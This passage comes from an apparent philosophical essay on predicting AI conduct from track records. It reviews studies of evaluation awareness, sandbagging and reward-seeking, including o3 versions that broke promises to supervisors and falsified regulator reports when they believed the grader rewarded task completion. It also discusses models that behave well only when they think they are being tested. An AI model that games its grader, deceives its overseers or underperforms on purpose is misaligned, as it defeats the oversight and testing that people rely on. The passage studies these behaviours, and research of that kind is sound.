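where *c* allows for a general tendency to act or hold back, and *β* measures how sharply the model responds to the cut-off. Suppose *c* is 1 and *β* is 3, and the model's degree of belief is 30 percent. With a cut-off of 20 percent, the predicted chance that it will act is about 83 percent. With a cut-off of one third, the chance is about 39 percent.

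For highly capable models, the predictions had a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95. This is roughly the chance that the forecaster will correctly order two cases with different responses, and guessing would score 0.5. The predictions also accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the responses (*R*²). Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference.

The forecaster also worked on kinds of prompt it had not seen. Smolin and Wilder trained it on two ways of posing the problem and tested it on the third, then did the same with the three domains, and also tested it on cases where both the wording and the domain were new. For the most capable models, the forecaster ranked cases almost perfectly, and *R*² was still about 0.6 to 0.8.

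Less capable models were harder to predict, especially with unfamiliar wording or in a new domain. Their decisions often depended on how the prompt described the problem. When the prompt described the decision as a bet, many needed to be more confident before they would act. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models that Smolin and Wilder compared in detail, came closest to following the stated cut-offs however the prompt expressed them.

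These results partly answer Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about instability, since the best models were fairly stable under changes of wording. They are also some evidence for a modest version of premise 1, if we assume that more capable models understand more. But an observer could have used these predictions without making that assumption. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. That sceptic could use the same hidden number to predict whether a model would accept a bet. Even if the models are mimics, something in them kept their conduct consistent across different ways of posing the problem, which contradicts premise 3 if it is read as a claim about regular conduct.

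The forecaster had a large advantage because it always saw some of the model's responses about the case in question, even in a new domain. The experiment therefore shows how well we can predict a model's decisions about a patient from its belief about that patient, but not that we could predict its belief about a new patient from the medical details alone. The best models' beliefs are easy to find out by asking, because the answer to a single question about the probability gave more than 90 percent of the predictive performance that all the other responses gave together.

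The answer may also change from one conversation to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers about a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A forecaster predicting a model's decision in one conversation should therefore ask about its belief in that conversation, though its answers in other conversations still help somewhat.

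All the unknowns in the study had two possible values, such as sick or healthy, and each decision was independent of the others. Smolin and Wilder leave to future work whether attributing beliefs predicts behaviour as well in other kinds of task, such as long projects in which an agent has to form and revise a plan.

### Two models of the same clinic

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind ask how much an observer can predict about a system in conditions where nobody has yet watched it.

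Their assumptions favour the observer. They assume that the system behaves as if a world model guides its choices, whether or not it contains anything that looks like one. They also assume that the model is right about the effects of every available decision in the environment where the observer has watched the system, a condition they call grounding. Finally, they assume that the system always chooses whatever its model rates as best for achieving a goal, and that the observer knows the goal.

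Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one of its options, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. If a system has three options and the observer can rule out only the most dangerous, the system is weakly but not strongly predictable. Ruling out that option could still be enough to make the system safe to use.

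In the main example, a medical AI chooses whichever of two treatments, A or B, it expects to work for more patients. The patients fall into five equally common types, which are hidden from the observer. Types 1 and 4 have healthy blood pressure and the others don't. The hospital then considers using the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure.

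The table shows which treatments work for each type. The last two columns describe two different models that the AI could have.

| Patient type | Healthy blood pressure already? | What works without the second drug | What works with it, on model 1 | What works with it, on model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | B | B | B |
| 2 | No | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | No | A | B | A |
| 4 | Yes | A and B | A and B | A and B |
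| 5 | No | Neither | B | A |
| Success rate of A | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Success rate of B | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Without the second drug, the two models make the same predictions for every type of patient. An AI with either model will choose B, and the observer will see the same results however long they watch. With the second drug, an AI with model 1 will still choose B, because it expects B to work for 80 percent of patients and A for only 20 percent. An AI with model 2 will switch to A, which it expects to work for 80 percent, compared with 40 percent for B.

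The models have to agree about types 1 and 4, because the second drug doesn't change these patients' blood pressure. Nobody has seen types 2, 3 and 5 with healthy blood pressure, so the observer can't tell what the AI expects to happen to them.

Theorem 1 in the paper shows that, after a change like this, an observer can be sure the AI will never choose an option exactly when the best result the AI could expect from it is worse than the worst it could expect from some other option. If no option can be ruled out this way, there are always two models that fit everything the observer has seen but lead to different choices.

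We can work out the range for each treatment from the observed results. Let *q* be the share of patients who already had healthy blood pressure, and let *s* be the share who both had healthy blood pressure and recovered on the treatment. If the AI has no other information about individual patients, the success rate it expects with the second drug is between

*s* and *s* + (1 − *q*).

The lower figure is correct if the treatment fails for everyone whose blood pressure the drug changes, and the higher figure is correct if it works for all of them. In the example, *q* is 0.4. For A, *s* is 0.2, so the range is 0.2 to 0.8. For B, *s* is 0.4, so the range is 0.4 to 1. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

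The observer could better predict the AI's choice if healthy blood pressure had been more common. Suppose 90 percent of patients already had it, and 60 percent of those on B both had it and recovered, compared with 30 percent of those on A. The AI would expect B to work for at least 60 percent of patients taking the second drug, and A for at most 40 percent, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B.

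These ranges also mean that the observer can rule out a treatment only if more than half of the earlier patients already had healthy blood pressure. In Bellot and colleagues' example, just 40 percent did, so no pattern of recoveries could have made the AI's choice predictable.

Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the system in several environments can narrow the ranges. In this example, a trial with the second drug would show which treatment the AI prefers. But if the AI learns only that something about patients' blood pressure will change, but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the record contains.

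Bellot and colleagues also show what happens when their assumptions are only roughly true. They measure how much better the AI expects B to be than A on a scale from −1 to 1. In the original example, the lowest value that fits the observations is −0.4. If the AI's model of the ordinary clinic may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, the lowest value falls to about −0.55. The AI might also be pursuing its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90 percent of the cases where that measure shows a patient is healthy. The observer can then be sure only that the value is at least −0.64. If the AI's goal could be completely unrelated to the one the observer has in mind, the observations don't narrow the range at all.

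### What the theorem means for premise 1

Each version of the medical AI has an accurate model of the ordinary clinic, so on the model-based account it understands that clinic. Each also behaves coherently when patients start taking the second drug, because it works out its choice from the same model as before. Premise 1 could therefore be true of both versions. But the observer can't predict which treatment the AI will choose, because they don't know which model it has.

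A system can therefore behave coherently and still not be predictable from its record. Unlike Ruth and Paul, the two agents in Bellot and colleagues' example both understand the work they have been doing. They have the same record but will do opposite things. A hospital that learned its AI understands its training environment would still not know which of the two agents it had.

Such predictions may still work in practice, despite the theorem. It allows for every model that fits the observations, however strange, just as Goodman's grue fits every emerald examined so far. A doctor who knows how the drugs work might have good reason to think model 2 very unlikely. That wouldn't prove the AI doesn't have model 2, but it could justify high confidence in an AI that had learned a lot of medicine.

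The observer could also ask the AI how likely each treatment is to work for patients taking the second drug. In the theorem, the observer sees only which treatments the AI chose and what happened to the patients. Smolin and Wilder found that the probabilities capable AI models stated were a good guide to their decisions, so an answer of 80 percent for B would be evidence for model 1. Asking would not help if the AI had a reason to mislead the hospital, or if it gave one probability when asked and acted on another.

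The theorem doesn't cover systems without a world model, so it can't show whether mimics are more or less predictable than systems that understand. Suppose a hospital installs a machine that always dispenses whichever treatment had the higher success rate in last year's records, regardless of what other drugs a patient is taking. In the ordinary clinic, it would dispense B, just as the two versions of the AI would. It would still dispense B to a patient taking the second drug, and anyone who knew its rule could predict this without knowing any medicine.

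## How understanding can make conduct harder to predict

One version of the medical AI behaves coherently but still acts differently from how it has in the past. Understanding can lead to such changes in two ways. An agent that understands its reasons for acting will act differently when those reasons change. If it also knows when it is being assessed, it may behave well only while it thinks the assessment is going on.

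### When the reasons change

Suppose Ruth and Paul have both told callers for a year that two particular drugs are safe together. Then a safety notice warns that the combination can damage the liver. Ruth reads it and starts telling callers to avoid the combination, while Paul keeps reciting the old reply. An observer who knows their past answers but hasn't seen the notice will predict Paul's next answer correctly and get Ruth's wrong.

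Suppose that new research changes the right answer to 5 percent of the questions on Paul's list each year. Ruth keeps up with all of it, and Paul repeats last year's answer 99 percent of the time. If the observer predicts that both will repeat last year's answers, the observer will be right 99 percent of the time about Paul and 95 percent about Ruth. If the observer predicts only that their answers will be correct, the observer will be right every time about Ruth and 94 percent of the time about Paul.

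The weak conclusion, that a mimic's record is a poorer guide than the record of a system that understands, is therefore false for some predictions. In this case, it holds for predicting whether the answers will be correct, but not for predicting what they will be.

To predict Ruth's new answer, the observer has to know about the notice, that Ruth has read it, and that she wants to keep callers safe. Last year's record contains no information about the notice. Hume's prisoner, who thought the jailer as immovable as the walls, similarly overlooked that the jailer, unlike the walls, might respond to a large enough bribe.

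### The honest shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers the same prices as everyone else. Each customer "is honestly served" (in the translation in *Primary texts for Kantian ethics*), but we can't infer that the shopkeeper acts from duty. When buyers can easily go elsewhere, he also has a selfish reason to be fair, since he might lose their business if he weren't. Velleman, writing about the *Groundwork*, contrasts him with a second shopkeeper, who would like to short-change people and refrains only because it is wrong.

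Kant wanted to know which actions have moral worth, and the example wasn't about prediction. But it raises the question of what the first shopkeeper will do when honesty stops paying. Suppose he can gain 2 pounds by overcharging a customer, and will lose 400 pounds of trade if anyone finds out. If *p* is the chance of discovery, cheating pays when

2 > 400 × *p*,

which means when *p* is below 0.5 percent. A local child's parents might notice the overcharge 5 percent of the time, so cheating the child would cost him 20 pounds on average. With a tourist who is about to leave town for good, the chance might be 0.1 percent and the average cost 40 pence. He will therefore serve the child honestly and cheat the tourist, whereas the second shopkeeper will be honest with both.

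If all their customers so far have been local, the two men have the same record, and more honest sales to locals won't help an observer tell them apart because both men would make those sales. Suppose the observer thinks the two motives equally likely and expects a selfish shopkeeper to cheat 90 percent of customers in the tourist's position. The chance that the shopkeeper will overcharge the next tourist is then 45 percent, whether the record contains ten honest sales to locals or ten thousand. One honest sale to a tourist would raise the observer's confidence that the shopkeeper is dutiful from 50 to 91 percent, and a second would raise it to 99 percent.

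The selfish shopkeeper's conduct changes for a reason, unlike the arbitrary switches in Arvan's argument. The rule "make as much money as possible" is also so simple that a forecaster cannot dismiss it.

Kant thought the difficulty extended beyond shopkeepers. In the Saylor Academy text of the *Groundwork*, he says it is "always doubtful" whether people who do what duty requires do it strictly from duty. The doubt therefore applies even to people who understand morality well, and may be greater for them because they also understand what others will think of their conduct.

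### Responding to a test without knowing about the tester

A vending machine charges children and tourists the same price, even when the tourist is about to leave, because it can't represent a customer who might complain. More generally, deliberate deception involves trying to make someone believe something false, so a system can't deliberately deceive an assessor if it can't represent anyone as assessing it.

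A system that does not understand can still behave differently in tests. Volkswagen's software responded to the driving pattern of an emissions test, but only its designers needed to have regulators in mind. A language model might similarly respond to a common feature of test questions, such as an unlikely emergency, because developers selected the model for doing well on questions of that kind.

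A test result can mislead whether a model responds to a fixed cue or reasons about who might be watching, but testers can correct for a fixed cue more easily. If a model behaves well only when it meets an unlikely emergency, testers who remove the emergency will see its ordinary behaviour. The second kind of model could still work out from some other detail that it is in a test.

Language models can sometimes tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) distinguishes this ability from a model's propensity to consider whether it is being tested and act on the answer, and measures only the ability. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that whether a model detects a test, whether it then changes its behaviour and how it internally represents the difference between tests and real use can vary partly independently. It also describes research on covert misconduct in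 which models could behave better when they reasoned explicitly that they were being tested. Misconduct could increase when researchers removed that reasoning, so part of those models' good conduct was an effect of the testing.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Developers give many language models an incentive similar to the shopkeeper's. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two tendencies produce identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers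 want.

To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about their graders. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one period of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a world where the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. For another, the preferences were reversed. The choice doesn't affect how the code runs, so a change in a copy's style would show whose preference it was following.

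The documents had to give the grader and the users opposite preferences because, in preliminary experiments, a model that learned what one party wanted often inferred that others wanted it too. A change of style then didn't show whom the model was trying to please. The documents also described only what people and graders wanted. If they had described how AI models behaved, a model might have imitated that behaviour.

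Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party correctly, but was less successful with a model trained to please users. They then compared the four versions of o3 on 14 sets of coding tasks, setting the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over the tasks, later versions sided more with the grader in all three conflicts. Their behaviour changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

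In another experiment, on honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The two versions differed in a similar way in a task that tempted them to falsify reports to a regulator.

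These figures show how a system can become harder to predict from its record but easier to predict from its beliefs. Suppose an observer must guess whether a copy will keep its promise, and the two beliefs about the grader are equally common. The table shows how often the observer's best guess would be right.

| Version of o3 | Observer doesn't know what the copy believes | Observer knows |
|---|---|---|
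| Early | 68% | 68% |
| Late | 52% | 89% |

The best guess is always that the early version will keep its promise, so learning what it believes doesn't improve the guess. An observer who doesn't know what the late version believes can predict whether it will keep its promise little better than chance, but one who does know will usually be right.

The experiment didn't measure understanding, and a late version might be more sensitive to its grader without understanding honesty any better. The documents may also have affected the models in other ways, since both sets made the early version break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. These versions had no safety training, so we can't infer from the results how often the o3 that OpenAI released would break a promise. But the results do show that continued training can make conduct depend more on what a model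 thinks its assessor wants.

### Predictions that rest on inability

An observer who can't discover a system's motives may still be able to rule out actions that the system lacks the ability to perform. A shopkeeper who can't add up won't run an elaborate accounting fraud, even if he wants to.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used this kind of reasoning in October 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned conduct. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was relatively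 lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

The prediction rules out only one kind of outcome, but it doesn't depend on whether the models understand anything or on knowing their goals.

Predictions of this kind go out of date as systems improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. On METR's largely software-based tasks, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, so next year's models may routinely complete tasks that are far too long for this year's.

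It is also hard to establish that a model can't do something. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that they were not hard enough to put an upper limit on what the model could do. Drawing on some further evidence, METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

A system that knows it is being assessed could also fail on purpose. In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that those capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. A failed test is good evidence of inability only if the system was trying to pass. Observers who rely on a system's inability therefore can't entirely avoid asking about its motives.

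### Evidence that an ordinary record leaves out

An observer can learn a good deal about an agent that responds to reasons by changing the reasons and watching what happens. The hospital could show Ruth a draft safety notice and ask what she would now tell callers. If she changes only her advice about the drugs in the notice, the hospital has learned something that a year of routine calls might not have revealed. It still has to keep up with new research to know when to expect her advice to change.

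If an agent might behave well only for its assessor, the most useful evidence is how it behaves when it believes that nobody is watching and that it would gain from misconduct. The belief has to be genuine. A shopkeeper who suspects that a tourist is an inspector will charge the right price, so we cannot infer his motive from his honesty.

Developers can look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a language model remarks on being tested in safety evaluations with how often it does so in real use. If the remarks are much more common in evaluations, the evaluations may be too artificial to show how the model will behave elsewhere. The report warns that a model may recognise a test without remarking on it.

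If researchers change a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards, they don't have to convince it that it is unobserved. But Højmark and colleagues found that models could recognise a cruder version of this method as a test when the instructions openly described a conflict between a grader's wishes and someone else's. In one case, a model sided with the users because it thought the graders would reward this. An observer who saw only the choice would have taken it for loyalty to the users. Teaching the beliefs in advance makes models less likely to recognise the test, because the task instructions then need not mention the conflict.

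A system's internal activity can provide evidence when its conduct and remarks do not. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple programs could use this activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. The models' activity therefore differs between the two kinds of prompt, but the difference might come from something as superficial as writing style.

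As with Othello-GPT's representation of the board, researchers can alter the activity to test whether it affects behaviour. Højmark and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5. When the researchers weakened the model's representation of its grader, its behaviour changed and its scores in training fell. That is much better evidence that the model was acting on what it represented about the grader. Such experiments also help when a model's reasons may change, because an observer who knows which representations guide its conduct knows better which changes to watch for.

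### When the aims are known

A defender of premise 1 can reply that conduct can change and still be coherent. Ruth's new advice makes sense to anyone who knows that she has read the safety notice and wants to protect callers. The selfish shopkeeper's conduct makes sense too, and someone who knows that he wants only money can predict that he will be honest with the child and dishonest with the tourist. In the promise experiment, the late version was the easier one to predict once the observer knew what it believed about the grader.

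This is a good defence of premise 1, because it explains how an agent's conduct can change and still follow from something stable. It gives less support to the claim that understanding makes a track record more trustworthy, because the observer has to know the agent's aims. The observer may not be able to infer them from the record if several different aims would have led to the same conduct. For example, knowing only that its shopkeeper understood business would give a hospital no more reason to trust him with a tourist.

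Even an observer who knows an agent's aims may be unable to predict what it will do. The hospital manager, for example, trusts Ruth's advice but couldn't predict it. The shopkeeper will cheat whenever it is safe, but he may judge when it is safe better than the observer can. If he knows that the tourist's sister lives across the street and the observer doesn't, he will charge the right price when the observer expects him to cheat.
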